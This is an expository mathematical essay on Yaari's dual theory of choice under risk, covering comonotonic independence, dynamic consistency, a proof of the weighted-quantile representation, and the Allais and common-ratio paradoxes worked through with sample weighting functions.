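A convenient way to test either axiom is to find a prospect's certainty equivalent, replace the prospect with that sure amount in a mixture, and see whether the mixture's value changes. Principi and colleagues use independence in this form because a sure amount is comonotonic with everything, so only one pair needs checking for comonotonicity. Dora and Eugene both value the heads bet X at 25. Here are their certainty equivalents for three kinds of mixture, first with X and then with the sure 25.

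| Mixture | Dora | Eugene |
|---|---|---|
| Hold half of it and half of C, which pays 40 on heads and 20 on tails | 25 and 25 | 33.2 and 27.3 |
| Hold half of it and half of C′, which pays 20 on heads and 40 on tails | 30 and 25 | 37.3 and 27.3 |
| Toss another coin: heads, get it; tails, get 100 | 56.25 and 43.75 | 56.25 and 56.25 |

C is comonotonic with X, so comonotonic independence requires the two numbers in the first row to be equal. Dora passes and Eugene fails. C′ moves against X, so the axiom doesn't apply to the second row. The gap of 5 between Dora's numbers there is the value she places on the hedge. The third row tests mixture independence, which only Eugene passes.

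A risk-averse person's preferences cannot satisfy both mixture independence and comonotonic independence. A ranking that satisfies order, continuity and mixture independence can be represented by expected utility. Comonotonic independence, applied to sure amounts alone, then adds the shift and scaling properties from the previous section, and only a linear utility function has both. Let A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x) be the risk aversion of the utility function u at x. The shift property makes A(x) a constant k (constant absolute risk aversion), and the scaling property makes x·A(x) constant too (constant relative risk aversion). But x·k is the same for every x only if k = 0, so u″ = 0 and u is linear.

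The same conclusion follows without derivatives. Scale u so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and let λ be the value of a coin toss between 0 and 1, so that u(λ) = ½. A toss between any a and b is then worth a + λ(b − a).

- The toss between 0 and λ has utility ¼ and is worth λ².
- The toss between λ and 1 has utility ¾ and is worth 2λ − λ².
- The toss between those two amounts has utility ½, so it is worth λ. By the formula it is worth λ² + λ(2λ − 2λ²) = 3λ² − 2λ³.

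Setting 3λ² − 2λ³ equal to λ and dividing by λ gives 2λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0, so λ is ½ or 1. λ can't be 1, because u(1) = 1, not ½. So λ = ½, which means every coin toss is worth its midpoint, and a continuous u with this property is a straight line.

### Is comonotonic independence reasonable?

The main argument for the axiom, which Galichon and Henry give, is that if X, Y and Z are all good in the same states and bad in the same states, Z hedges X no more than it hedges Y. Adding Z to both should therefore not change their ranking.

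This removes one reason for the ranking to change, but Eugene has another. Half of C guarantees him at least 10, so he minds the risk in X less and now prefers the mixture that contains X to the one that contains the sure 25. Many people would be nervous about a gamble when poor but happy to take it when rich, and comonotonic independence does not allow wealth to have this effect.

The axiom also requires valuations to scale in proportion to payoffs. Because Dora values an even chance of 100 at 25, she has to value an even chance of a million at 250,000 and an even chance of 1 at 0.25. Someone might find 250,000 sensible but 0.25 absurdly cautious. Principi and colleagues think linear utility is reasonable for moderate stakes. They describe unrestricted additivity of payoffs as natural in finance but highly restrictive for individual choice. The objection to proportional scaling seems weakest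 for the kind of decision maker Yaari had in mind, a firm that cares only about profit, and strongest for a household deciding about its savings.

The coin-toss argument for mixture independence, that the person gets one prospect or the other and never both, also doesn't support this axiom. As Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Samuelson relied on this argument when he wrote that a third prize should have no "contaminating" effect on the ranking of the first two. But a person who holds shares of two prospects receives both payments at once, and it would be surprising if the payments never interacted.

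Another complaint is that the axiom presupposes a role for ranks, because comonotonicity is a condition about them. *Dual Betweenness* objects that all the axiom systems for rank-dependent theories refer explicitly to the order of outcomes, when ideally the importance of order would follow from the axioms. Its own axioms do not mention order and yield a generalisation of the dual theory. The complaint is about elegance and gives no one a reason to choose differently.

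### Plans that change midway

The most serious argument against giving up mixture independence is that someone who does so will make plans and then abandon them. Howard Raiffa illustrated this in 1968 with an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, an example Lotito retells. You draw a ball at nine o'clock. If it is orange, you get a fixed prize. If it is white, you choose between a million for certain and L, which pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. At 8.55 you have to say what you would choose if the ball is white.

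If the prize for orange is a million, this is the choice between Allais's A and B, and a person with the usual preferences announces that they will take the million. If the prize for orange is nothing, it is the choice between C and D, and they announce that they will take L. But at 9.05, once they are holding a white ball, they face the same choice in both cases, so whichever option they then prefer, they will go back on one of the two announcements.

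Dora has the same problem, and a trader could profit from it. Suppose she holds a prospect that pays 30 on heads and 100 on tails, which she values at 30 + 70 × 0.25 = 47.50. The trader offers to replace the 30 with a second coin toss between 0 and 100. That would give her 100 with probability 0.75, which she values at 56.25, so she pays 2 for the change. If the first coin lands heads, she holds a toss between 0 and 100, which she values at 25, so she pays another 2 to get the 30 back. She ends up with 26 on heads and 98 on tails, less in each case than the 30 or 100 she would have had without trading.

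In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) list Yaari himself among those who have made arguments of this kind. They also state Peter Hammond's general result, that a person maximises expected utility if two conditions hold. First, their behaviour in every decision tree fits a single ranking of the final odds, and this ranking is continuous and respects dominance. Second, their choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there, a condition Hammond calls consequentialism.

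The best-known reply is Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), which rejects consequentialism. Machina argues that consequentialism is a version over time of the separability that people like Dora reject, so an argument that assumes it begs the question. Dora has consumed the risk she has already run, but it is still relevant to her choice. After heads, she should keep evaluating the whole prospect, including the money that tails would have brought. Keeping the second toss then leaves her with the prospect she valued at 54.25 after the first fee. Trading back gives 26 on heads and 98 on tails, worth 26 + 72 × 0.25 = 44. She therefore refuses to trade back, and the trader makes only the 2 she was glad to pay.

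Lotito treats this as essentially the same behaviour as Edward McClennen's resolute choice, in which a person makes a plan and sticks to it. Under the alternative, sophisticated choice, Dora foresees that she would want the 30 back after heads, so she never buys the second toss. This also protects her from the trader, but she gives up a plan she prefers. In the Allais problems, a sophisticated chooser acts like an expected-utility maximiser.

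Gul and Lantto accept Machina's point about consequentialism but argue for a weaker condition. If everything a person could have had at the start is still available after they have run a risk, an option that was among the best at the start should still be among the best. This is hard to deny, but Dora violates it. She is indifferent between a sure 25 and a toss between 0 and 100. Suppose a coin first decides whether she gets 25 or gets to choose between the 25 and the toss. If she gets to choose, she has lost nothing, since the other side would only have given her 25. But if she follows Machina's advice and evaluates the whole prospect, choosing the toss means 0, 25 or 100 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. That is worth 25 × 0.5625 + 75 × 0.0625 = 18.75 to her, so she now strictly prefers the 25.

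Gul and Lantto prove that the weaker requirement is equivalent to betweenness for a person whose behaviour always fits one continuous ranking that respects dominance. Betweenness means that someone who is indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent between either of them and any probability mixture of the two. Betweenness also determines whether the person can solve a decision tree branch by branch. In their example, a commuter has two equally good plans for Monday. One is to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If driving in the rain and walking in the sun is a worse plan, the commuter can't decide what to do on a rainy day without first deciding what to do on a sunny one.

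Dora is in this position because the weight she puts on a payoff depends on how it ranks among the other possible payoffs. Machina's reply does protect her from the trader, but it requires her to keep track of every branch she has left behind, and sometimes to let a branch that cost her nothing change her mind. The 2018 paper *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* defends people like her because they may value prospects for their own sake, and not only for the outcomes they lead to. If Dora does care about the shape of the whole gamble, refusing the toss is not a mistake by her own standards. Someone who cares only about how much money they end up with cannot use this defence.

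## How the axioms lead to weighted quantiles

Dora passes Yaari's tests because her choices come from the formula. The representation theorem also shows the converse, that anyone who passes the tests ranks prospects as if by the formula, with a weighting function that we can infer from their choices.

The exact statement has payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and concerns a person who ranks all such prospects. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, respects dominance and satisfies comonotonic independence if and only if there is a continuous, strictly increasing f, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, such that

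X ≿ Y exactly when ∫ f(G_X(t)) dt ≥ ∫ f(G_Y(t)) dt, with both integrals running from t = 0 to t = 1.

Yaari's own statement has "nondecreasing" in place of "strictly increasing" because his dominance axiom, as EconPort gives it, allows a person to be indifferent between a 0.6 and a 0.7 chance of a prize. The proof below uses a stricter version, in which a better chance is always strictly preferred, so f can have no flat stretches.

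### Step 1: from prospects to quantile functions

A spinner stops at a random position U between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely. The payoffs of any prospect X can be lined up from worst to best along this interval, in proportion to their probabilities. The payoff at position U is Q_X(U), where Q_X is the quantile function of X. It has the same distribution as X, so by law invariance the person is indifferent between the two. A person's ranking of quantile functions therefore determines their ranking of prospects.

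The argument assumes that the world contains a source of chance, like a spinner, that can produce an event of any probability. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012) point out in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* that Yaari assumed this implicitly. If the only source of chance were a single toss of a fair coin, no bet would have a 0.3 chance of winning, and we could not infer f(0.3) from anyone's choices.

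Law invariance rules out preferring a bet on heads to the same bet on tails of a fair coin. Most of the proof would still work without it, but the formula would need a separate number for each event instead of one for each probability. It would then be a Choquet integral, which economists use when people bet on events with unknown odds.

### Step 2: independence without the proviso

Suppose one spin of the spinner, U, determines the payoffs Q₁(U), Q₂(U) and Q₃(U) of three prospects with quantile functions Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃. No payoff falls as U rises, so the prospects are comonotonic. A mixture of any two of them also never falls as U rises, so its quantile function is the same mixture of their quantile functions, for example αQ₁ + (1 − α)Q₃.

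Comonotonic independence now becomes dual independence, a condition on quantile functions with no exceptions:

if Q₁ ≿ Q₂, then αQ₁ + (1 − α)Q₃ ≿ αQ₂ + (1 − α)Q₃.

The identity fails for prospects that hedge each other, such as the heads bet and the tails bet. Holding half of each gives a flat quantile function, but the average of their quantile functions jumps at the middle ticket.

### Step 3: certainty equivalents add up

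The certainty equivalent of X, written V(X), is the sure amount that is exactly as good as X. By dominance, X is at least as good as a sure 0 and no better than a sure 1. Continuity implies that as the sure amount rises from 0 to 1, the person cannot go from preferring X to preferring the sure amount without being indifferent at some point, so such an amount exists. It is unique because more money for sure is strictly better.

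Guriev (2001), in *On Microfoundations of the Dual Theory of Choice*, shows in a few lines that these amounts behave linearly, using only independence and the fact that a sure amount is comonotonic with every random variable.

- The person is indifferent between X and V(X). Mixing both with a sure 0 leaves them indifferent between αX and αV(X), so V(αX) = αV(X).
- Suppose X and Y are comonotonic, and the person holds half of each. Replacing X with V(X) makes no difference to them, and neither does then replacing Y with V(Y). They end up with ½V(X) + ½V(Y) for sure, so this is what ½X + ½Y is worth.
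- ½X + ½Y is X + Y scaled down by half. If X + Y never exceeds 1, the scaling rule therefore gives V(X + Y) = V(X) + V(Y).

Without continuity, a prospect may have no certainty equivalent. Suppose someone ranks prospects by their worst payoff and uses the mean only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, and satisfies both dominance and comonotonic independence. This person prefers a 0.9 chance of 1 to a sure 0, because the worst payoffs are equal and the bet has a higher mean. But they prefer any positive sure amount to the bet, because the bet's worst payoff is 0. So no sure amount is exactly as good as the bet.

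### Step 4: bets reveal the weighting function

Let f(p) be the value of a bet that pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. This is well defined because, by law invariance, all bets with the same chance of winning have the same value. An impossible win is worth 0 and a certain one is worth 1, so f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. By dominance, a higher chance of winning is worth more, so f is increasing.

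Without dominance, f could decrease as p rises. For example, suppose a person scores each prospect by its mean minus the average gap between two independent plays of it. This score is continuous, and it satisfies comonotonic independence because it is linear in quantile functions. Two plays of a bet with chance p of winning 1 differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the bet's score is p − 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.1 the score is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08, so the person would rather have nothing than a free 10% chance of winning 1.

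f is continuous because the ranking is continuous. The area between the exceedance curves of two bets with chances p and q is |p − q|, so bets with nearly equal chances are close, and so are their certainty equivalents.

### Step 5: a prospect is a stack of bets

Let W pay 0.2, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Holding W is the same as holding three layers. The bottom layer pays 0.2 for certain, the middle layer pays a further 0.3 if W pays at least 0.5, and the top layer pays a further 0.5 if W pays 1. Suppose Dora says that a 0.7 chance of winning 1 is worth 0.49 to her and a 0.2 chance is worth 0.04.

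| Layer | Pays | Chance | Value of a bet on 1 with this chance | Value of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.147 |
| Top | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The scaling rule gives the value of each layer. The top layer never pays unless the middle one does, so the layers are comonotonic and the value of W is the sum of their values, 0.367. The interviewer now knows what W is worth to Dora without having asked her about it. Any prospect with finitely many payoffs can be split into layers in this way, and the five-step procedure for computing V adds up their values.

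Eugene, whose utility function is √x, shows why adding up the values of the layers requires comonotonic independence. Like Dora, he values the two bets at 0.49 and 0.04, and he agrees with her on the value of each layer offered on its own. But he values W at (0.3√0.2 + 0.5√0.5 + 0.2)² = 0.473, which is more than the sum of those layer values, because the guaranteed 0.2 makes him less nervous about the layers above it.

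### Step 6: prospects with infinitely many payoffs

Rounding every payoff of X down to the nearest hundredth gives a prospect that never pays more than X and never pays less than X minus 0.01. By dominance, and because adding a sure 0.01 adds 0.01 to the value, V(X) lies between the value of the rounded prospect and that value plus 0.01. The area under f(G) lies between the same two numbers. Finer rounding makes this range as narrow as we like, so V(X) equals the area.

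For example, if every payoff from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the rounded prospect is worth 0.328 to Dora, so her value for the original lies between 0.328 and 0.338. The area formula gives ∫ (1 − t)² dt = 1/3.

This step needs very little continuity, less than Yaari assumed. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński count two prospects as close only if their payoffs, ranked from worst to best, are close at every position. A sure 1 and a 0.999 chance of 1 are close when measured by the area between their distributions, but their worst payoffs are 1 and 0. Under this weaker continuity axiom the same formula holds, but f may jump. For example, a person who values every prospect at the average of its worst payoff and its mean satisfies all the conditions. For this person, f(p) = p/2 for every p below 1, and f jumps to 1 at p = 1.

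### The expected utility theorem on its side

Yaari's own proof used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem instead of building the formula from bets. He described the idea as laying their result "on its side" (quoted in Guriev 1999, the working-paper version of the same article).

Payoffs and probabilities both run from 0 to 1, so a prospect's staircase still describes a prospect after the axes change places. Turning W's staircase on its side gives a new prospect W*, in which the thickness of each layer becomes a probability and the chance of each layer becomes a payoff. W* pays 1 with probability 0.2, 0.7 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 with probability 0.5. For an expected-utility maximiser with the utility function p², its utility is

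0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.367,

which is Dora's value for W. Her weighting function has become a utility function.

Flipping also works for a whole ranking of prospects. If we mix the payoffs of W and Z, pairing their tickets by position, the flipped result is a probability mixture of W* and Z*. A ranking that satisfies Yaari's independence axiom therefore satisfies mixture independence after flipping. Flipping preserves continuity, because the area between two staircases is the same from either axis, and it also preserves dominance. By the expected utility theorem, the person ranks flipped prospects by the average of some utility function. When we flip back, that average is the area under f(G).

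Expected utility theory and the dual theory mirror each other, with payoffs and probabilities swapped. The swap turns a sure amount p into a bet that pays 1 with chance p and 0 otherwise, and vice versa. In expected utility theory, the utility of that bet is p, just as the dual value of the sure amount p is p.

The flip requires a fixed upper limit on payoffs. Without one, a layer of thickness 5 would become a probability of 5. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński let each prospect have its own bounds and assume no common bound, so they could not use this proof.

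### One proof for both theories

A geometric argument proves both theorems. Its simplest case has two equally likely tickets, so each prospect is a point (a, b), where a is the worse payoff and b the better one. The argument takes every pair of prospects between which the person has a strict preference, subtracts the less preferred point from the more preferred one, and collects the differences. Dora prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), so her collection contains (0.5, −0.5).

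The axioms give this collection a definite shape.

- Any mixture of two differences is also in it. If P ≻ P′ and R ≻ R′, applying independence twice shows that a mixture of P and R is better than the same mixture of P′ and R′.
- Multiplying a difference by a positive number keeps it in the collection.
- A small enough nudge in any direction also keeps it there, because by continuity a small change can't overturn a strict preference.
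- The collection does not contain (0, 0), because nobody strictly prefers a prospect to itself.

A convex set like this lies on one side of some line through the origin. Dora's line is 0.75d₁ + 0.25d₂ = 0, and every difference in her collection makes the left side positive. The coefficients are the weights she puts on the worse and the better ticket. With a continuum of tickets, the line becomes a hyperplane and the two weights become a distribution of weight along the queue.

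For expected utility, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński apply the same argument to differences between probability distributions, and the hyperplane gives a utility for each payoff. The two proofs differ only in the last step, which expresses a linear value as an integral. Continuity of the ranking is enough for this step in expected utility, but the proof for quantile functions also needs dominance.

### The converse

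We must still check that anyone who uses the formula, with a continuous and strictly increasing f, satisfies the axioms. Ranking by a number is complete and transitive, and the area under f(G) respects dominance by the earlier argument. The strict part of dominance also holds, since a dominating prospect whose G is higher at some amount has a higher G over an interval of amounts, which makes the area strictly larger.

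For comonotonic independence, suppose X and Z have finitely many payoffs, and cut the queue of tickets into stretches on which neither changes. A stretch from position u to position v has weight f(1 − u) − f(1 − v), whatever the payoffs on it. The same weights therefore apply to X, to Z and to any mixture of them with tickets paired by position, so

V(αX + (1 − α)Z) = αV(X) + (1 − α)V(Z).

Replacing X with a prospect of equal or higher value cannot lower the right-hand side, as the axiom requires. Rounding extends the result to all other prospects.

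To prove continuity, let d be the area between two exceedance curves. Because f is continuous on a closed interval, for every ε there is a δ such that f changes by less than ε whenever its argument changes by less than δ. The curves can differ by δ or more only over amounts whose total length is at most d/δ. Since f never changes by more than 1, the two values differ by at most ε + d/δ. We can make this bound as small as we like by choosing a small ε first and then making d small enough. For f(p) = p², the values differ by at most 2d, because p² changes at most twice as fast as p.

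### Weighting functions without a density

The quantile form V = ∫ φ(u)Q(u) du, with φ(u) = f′(1 − u), requires f to be the integral of its slope. The axioms make f continuous, but a continuous function need not have this property.

The Cantor function is the standard example. It is constant on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, on the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. These flat stretches have a total length of 1, yet the function rises continuously from 0 to 1. Let g be a version of it whose whole rise happens between ¼ and ¾, and let f(p) be the average of g(p) and p. This f is continuous and strictly increasing, so a person with it satisfies every axiom. But its slope is ½ almost everywhere, so the quantile form would value a sure 1 at ½. The φ in that form leaves out the half of the person's weight that falls on a set of tickets with total length zero.

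Dentcheva and Ruszczyński avoid the problem by writing V = ∫ Q(u) dw(u), where w(u) = 1 − f(1 − u) is the total weight on the tickets up to position u. This integral weights the values of Q by changes in w, so it doesn't require the slope of w.

They also report an "incorrigible error" in an earlier attempt to prove that a density always exists, the main theorem of Guriev's 2001 article. That theorem extends Yaari's axioms to all prospects with a finite mean and states that the quantile weights form a bounded function φ. The error seems to be in a passage about two sequences of quantile functions that get closer and closer to each other. Guriev concludes from continuity that their values do too, but continuity guarantees this only when the sequences converge. The theorem is also false, because the Cantor-type f above gives every prospect with a finite mean a finite value and satisfies all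 of Guriev's axioms, but has no density.

A density is therefore an extra assumption about the person. It is a mild one, and f(p) = p² satisfies it.

### Payoffs without a bound

Many economic models use the normal distribution, which has no worst payoff. Guriev points out that Yaari's integral breaks down there. As t falls, G(t) approaches 1 and so does f(G(t)), so the area to the left of zero is infinite. Splitting the integral at zero solves the problem:

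V = ∫ f(G(t)) dt over t above 0, minus ∫ [1 − f(G(t))] dt over t below 0.

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove this form for prospects that are each bounded, with no single bound that covers them all. For the die game, whose payoffs run from −5 to 6, this form gives 0.78 − 2.47 = −1.69, as before.

Guriev uses the quantile form, which needs no starting point. If a prospect is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, Dora's weights φ(u) = 2(1 − u) give it a value of about 88.7, the expected value of the lower of two independent draws from it.

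Some weighting functions still give infinite values to prospects with finite means. Suppose a prospect always pays at least 1, and pays more than t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. Its mean is 2. With f(p) = √p, its value is 1 + ∫₁^∞ (1/t) dt, which is infinite, so a person with this f would prefer it to any sure amount. Guriev rules this out with an additional axiom, that every prospect with a finite mean lies strictly between two sure amounts. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, this axiom adds almost nothing, because every prospect already lies between a sure 0 and a sure 1.

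Bounded weights are enough to satisfy the new axiom, because if φ never exceeds K, then V is at most K times the average absolute payoff. Dora's weights never exceed 2, but the weights for √p grow without limit toward the best ticket. If we consider only prospects with finite variance, the weights may be unbounded as long as the integral of their square is finite, but those for √p narrowly fail even this condition.

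### Several goods

The proof requires ranking tickets from worst to best, which is impossible if the payoffs are bundles of goods. If one ticket pays 4 apples and 1 pear and another pays 1 apple and 3 pears, neither pays more of both. Payments in different currencies or at different dates cause the same problem, unless people treat them as perfect substitutes. Yaari had an earlier version for several goods, but Galichon and Henry object that it assumes independent risks and a separability axiom, which remove most of what makes the problem multidimensional.

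Their solution starts from another description of the quantile function. When a prospect's payoffs are assigned to positions in a queue, lining them up from worst to best maximizes the average of position times payoff. This description also works for bundles. Each ticket gets a label, which is a point with one coordinate per good, and bundles are assigned to labels to maximize the average of label times bundle, multiplied good by good and added up. Finding the best assignment is a problem of optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently.

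With only two labels, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the bundle of 4 apples and 1 pear scores 5 on the upper label and the other bundle scores 4, so the first bundle ranks higher. If the upper label is (1, 2) instead, the scores are 6 and 7, and the second bundle ranks higher. The order of the bundles therefore depends on the distribution of labels, which Galichon and Henry call the reference distribution. With a single good, any increasing labels give the same order, so Yaari didn't have to choose any.

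In the full theory, the labels have a continuous distribution. Prospects are comonotonic if the same assignment of labels is best for all of them, and the independence axiom applies to such prospects. Galichon and Henry prove that the person values a prospect by the average of φ(U) · Q(U), where U is a random label, Q(U) is the bundle assigned to it, and φ(U) gives a weight for each good. The theorem as printed makes these weights negative, which would mean that people dislike having more of a good. That contradicts the paper's dominance axiom, so the sign looks like a mistake.

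Their proof uses a derivative instead of the stack of bets. They assume that the person's value function is smooth, with a nonzero slope, at some prospect Z. When X, Y and Z share the same labels, independence implies that the person ranks X and Y the same way as tiny steps from Z toward X and toward Y. The slope at Z gives a linear ranking of tiny steps, so the ranking of X and Y is linear too.

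Risk aversion restricts the quantile weights more with several goods than with one. A risk-averse person who cares only about money can have any weights that never rise from the worst ticket to the best. With two or more goods, Galichon and Henry show that risk aversion forces φ(u) to be a constant minus a positive multiple of the label u. Differences between risk-averse people then come mainly from the reference distribution. This distribution has an observable counterpart, because if a market in equilibrium includes such a person, it must match, up to scale, the distribution of market prices for payments in different states of the world.

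## How to work the Allais choices under the dual theory

No utility function produces the popular answers to Allais's problems, the sure million in Problem 1 and the bet on 5 million in Problem 2. Under the dual theory, the answers depend only on the values of the weighting function f at 0.10, 0.11 and 0.99.

### Two conditions on f

With payoffs in millions, the five-step procedure gives the four options these values:

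V(A) = 1

V(B) = f(0.99) + 4f(0.10)

V(C) = f(0.11)

V(D) = 5f(0.10)

B, for example, has a step of 1 million that the person reaches with probability 0.99, and a further step of 4 million that they reach with probability 0.10. The popular choices therefore require

A over B: 4f(0.10) < 1 − f(0.99)

D over C: 4f(0.10) > f(0.11) − f(0.10)

To see why both can hold, write each option as a hundred tickets lined up from worst to best, with payoffs in millions.

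| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 89 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 to 100 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Swapping A for B gains 4 million on each of the top ten tickets and loses 1 million on ticket 1. Swapping C for D brings the same gains, but the 1 million is lost on ticket 90 instead. Under expected utility, every ticket has weight 0.01 regardless of its rank, so a person should accept both swaps or refuse both. Under the dual theory, ticket 1 has weight 1 − f(0.99) and ticket 90 has weight f(0.11) − f(0.10). A person who puts much more weight on ticket 1 than on ticket 90 can refuse the swap in Problem 1 and accept the one in Problem 2.

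The shared 0.89 chance matters because it determines the rank of the ticket the person gives up. That ticket is the worst of the hundred if the shared part pays a million, but if the shared part pays nothing, 89 others already pay nothing too. Tversky and Kahneman similarly describe Allais's example as showing that the difference between 0.99 and 1 affects preferences more than the difference between 0.10 and 0.11.

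Expected utility allows only A with C or B with D, while the dual theory allows all four pairs if f can have any shape. A risk-averse person, however, never puts more weight on a better ticket than on a worse one, so ticket 1 counts for at least as much as ticket 90. This rules out B with C, the rarer of the two reversals. Risk aversion therefore explains the direction of the reversal but does not guarantee that a reversal happens.

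### Powers of p

Here are the values for a risk-neutral person, for Dora with f(p) = p², and for someone with f(p) = p³.

| f(p) | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1.390 | 0.1100 | 0.5000 | B and D |
| p² | 1 | 1.020 | 0.0121 | 0.0500 | B and D |
| p³ | 1 | 0.974 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | A and D |

Dora narrowly fails the condition for Problem 1, because her weight on ticket 1 is 0.0199, which is less than the 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 added by the extra 4 million on the top ten tickets. With p³ instead, the top ten tickets add only 0.004. That is less than the weight on ticket 1, now 0.0297, and more than the weight on ticket 90, which is 0.0003, so both conditions hold.

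A person with the weighting function p³ values B at the average lowest payoff from three independent plays. The chance of at least one zero in three plays is almost 3%, and the chance of getting 5 million every time is only one in a thousand.

Every power between about 2.25 and 16.9 gives the Allais choices. Below this range, the person takes B and D. Above it, they are so cautious that even in Problem 2 they prefer an 11% chance of a million to a 10% chance of 5 million.

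### The common ratio problem

Kahneman and Tversky's best-known common ratio problem has smaller prizes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* and *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) both use it to illustrate the Allais paradox. People choose first between 3,000 for sure and a 0.8 chance of 4,000, and then between a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.20 chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. People often take the sure 3,000 in the first choice and the 0.20 chance of 4,000 in the second.

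Each bet has one prize, so its dual value is the prize times f of the chance of winning. The pattern requires

3,000 > 4,000 × f(0.8), so f(0.8) < 0.75

4,000 × f(0.20) > 3,000 × f(0.25), so f(0.20)/f(0.25) > 0.75

No power function can satisfy both conditions. If f(p) = pᵐ, then f(0.8) = 0.8ᵐ and f(0.20)/f(0.25) = (0.20/0.25)ᵐ = 0.8ᵐ, and the same number cannot be both below and above 0.75. For Dora the number is 0.64, so she takes the safer option both times.

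The failure has a more general cause. Under a power weighting function, a chance p of winning x is worth pᵐx, which equals (p·x^(1/m))ᵐ, so bets are ranked the same way as by p·x^(1/m), the expected utility of someone with u(x) = x^(1/m). Dora and Eugene, whose utility function is √x, therefore agree about every bet with a single prize, and can disagree only when a prospect has at least two different payoffs above zero. Expected utility rules out the common ratio effect, so power functions do too. Among continuous weighting functions, only power functions rule out a switch in either direction.

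The function f(p) = p/(2 − p) does fit. It halves the odds of winning:

- A 0.8 chance has odds of 4 to 1. Halving them gives 2 to 1, or a weight of 2/3, so the bet on 4,000 is worth 2,667, less than 3,000.
- A 0.25 chance of 3,000 has a weight of 1/7 and is worth 429.
- A 0.20 chance of 4,000 has a weight of 1/9 and is worth 444.

Halving the odds leaves a certain win certain but sharply reduces the weight of a 0.8 chance. When both chances are small, halving the odds reduces their weights by nearly the same factor, so the ratio between them barely changes.

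*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) illustrates the effect with larger numbers. A person who takes 100,000 for sure over a coin toss for 300,000 might also prefer a one-in-a-million ticket for 300,000 to a two-in-a-million ticket for 100,000. Kahneman and Tversky called the property of f behind such choices subproportionality, which means that for any fixed λ between 0 and 1, the ratio f(λp)/f(p) falls as p rises. In the common ratio problem λ is 0.8, so subproportionality implies that f(0.20)/f(0.25) is larger than f(0.8)/f(1). For power functions the two ratios are equal.

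A person whose weighting function is subproportional can switch only in the popular direction, and may not switch at all. For example, the function p/(1.2 − 0.2p) is subproportional, but it gives a 0.8 chance a weight of 0.77, so a person with this function takes the bet on 4,000 both times.

Sejdiu (2019), in *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences*, describes a harder case, in which the larger prize is exactly twice the smaller one and half as likely. People tend to prefer 3,000 with probability p to 6,000 with probability p/2 when p is high, and the reverse when p is low. The dual theory can reproduce this only if f(p/2) is less than half of f(p) for high p and more than half for low p. No convex f can do that, because convexity and f(0) = 0 imply that f(p/2) is never more than half of f(p). A risk-averse person in the dual theory therefore never strictly prefers the 6,000, however small the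 chances. Sejdiu's remedy, from joint work with Maik Dierkes, requires, in addition to subproportionality, that f(½) not exceed ½ and that f(p/2)/f(p) approach 1 as p goes to zero. Under the second condition, people stop distinguishing between tiny chances and so overvalue unlikely prizes.

Regret theory explains these choices differently. It holds that the value of a payoff depends on what the rejected option would have paid, and that people dislike getting less than that amount more than they like getting more. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that even a slight asymmetry of this kind can produce the common ratio choices, provided the two options are resolved by separate random draws.

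Tversky and Kahneman tested this proviso on an Allais-type pair of problems by making both options depend on the same events. Regret theory then adds up regrets event by event, so an event in which both options pay the same cancels out, as it does under expected utility. They gave 156 money managers two problems about the next day's move in the Dow Jones index, and just over half still reversed their choice. Nobody knows the odds of such a move, so the dual theory doesn't strictly apply to the experiment. But the result counts against regret as the explanation, and rank-dependent weights can account for it.

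### One function for both problems

The function p/(2 − p) gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.053 and a 99% chance a weight of 0.980. B is then worth 1.19 million, more than the certain 1 million from A, so a person with this function takes B and D in Allais's problems. The function lowers the weight of a 0.8 chance enough to produce the common choices in the common ratio problem, but the weight it gives the top ten tickets is not low enough, relative to that of ticket 1, to produce the common choice of A.

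A stronger version might work. The function

f(p) = p/(k − (k − 1)p)

divides the odds of winning by k, and k = 2 gives the function above. Each condition now becomes a condition on k.

- f(0.8) = 4/(k + 4), which is below 0.75 when k is above 4/3.
- f(0.20)/f(0.25) = (3k + 1)/(4k + 1), which is above 0.75 for every k.
- 4f(0.10) = 4/(9k + 1) and 1 − f(0.99) = k/(k + 99). The person takes A when 3k² − k − 132 > 0, that is, when k is above about 6.8.
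- f(0.11) is never more than about 1.11 times f(0.10) when k is at least 1, so the person always prefers D to C.

The smallest whole number that works is 7, which gives f(p) = p/(7 − 6p). The margins are thin:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Allais, Problem 1 | A: 1,000,000 | B: 996,462 |
| Allais, Problem 2 | C: 17,350 | D: 78,125 |
| Sure 3,000 or 0.8 chance of 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,455 |
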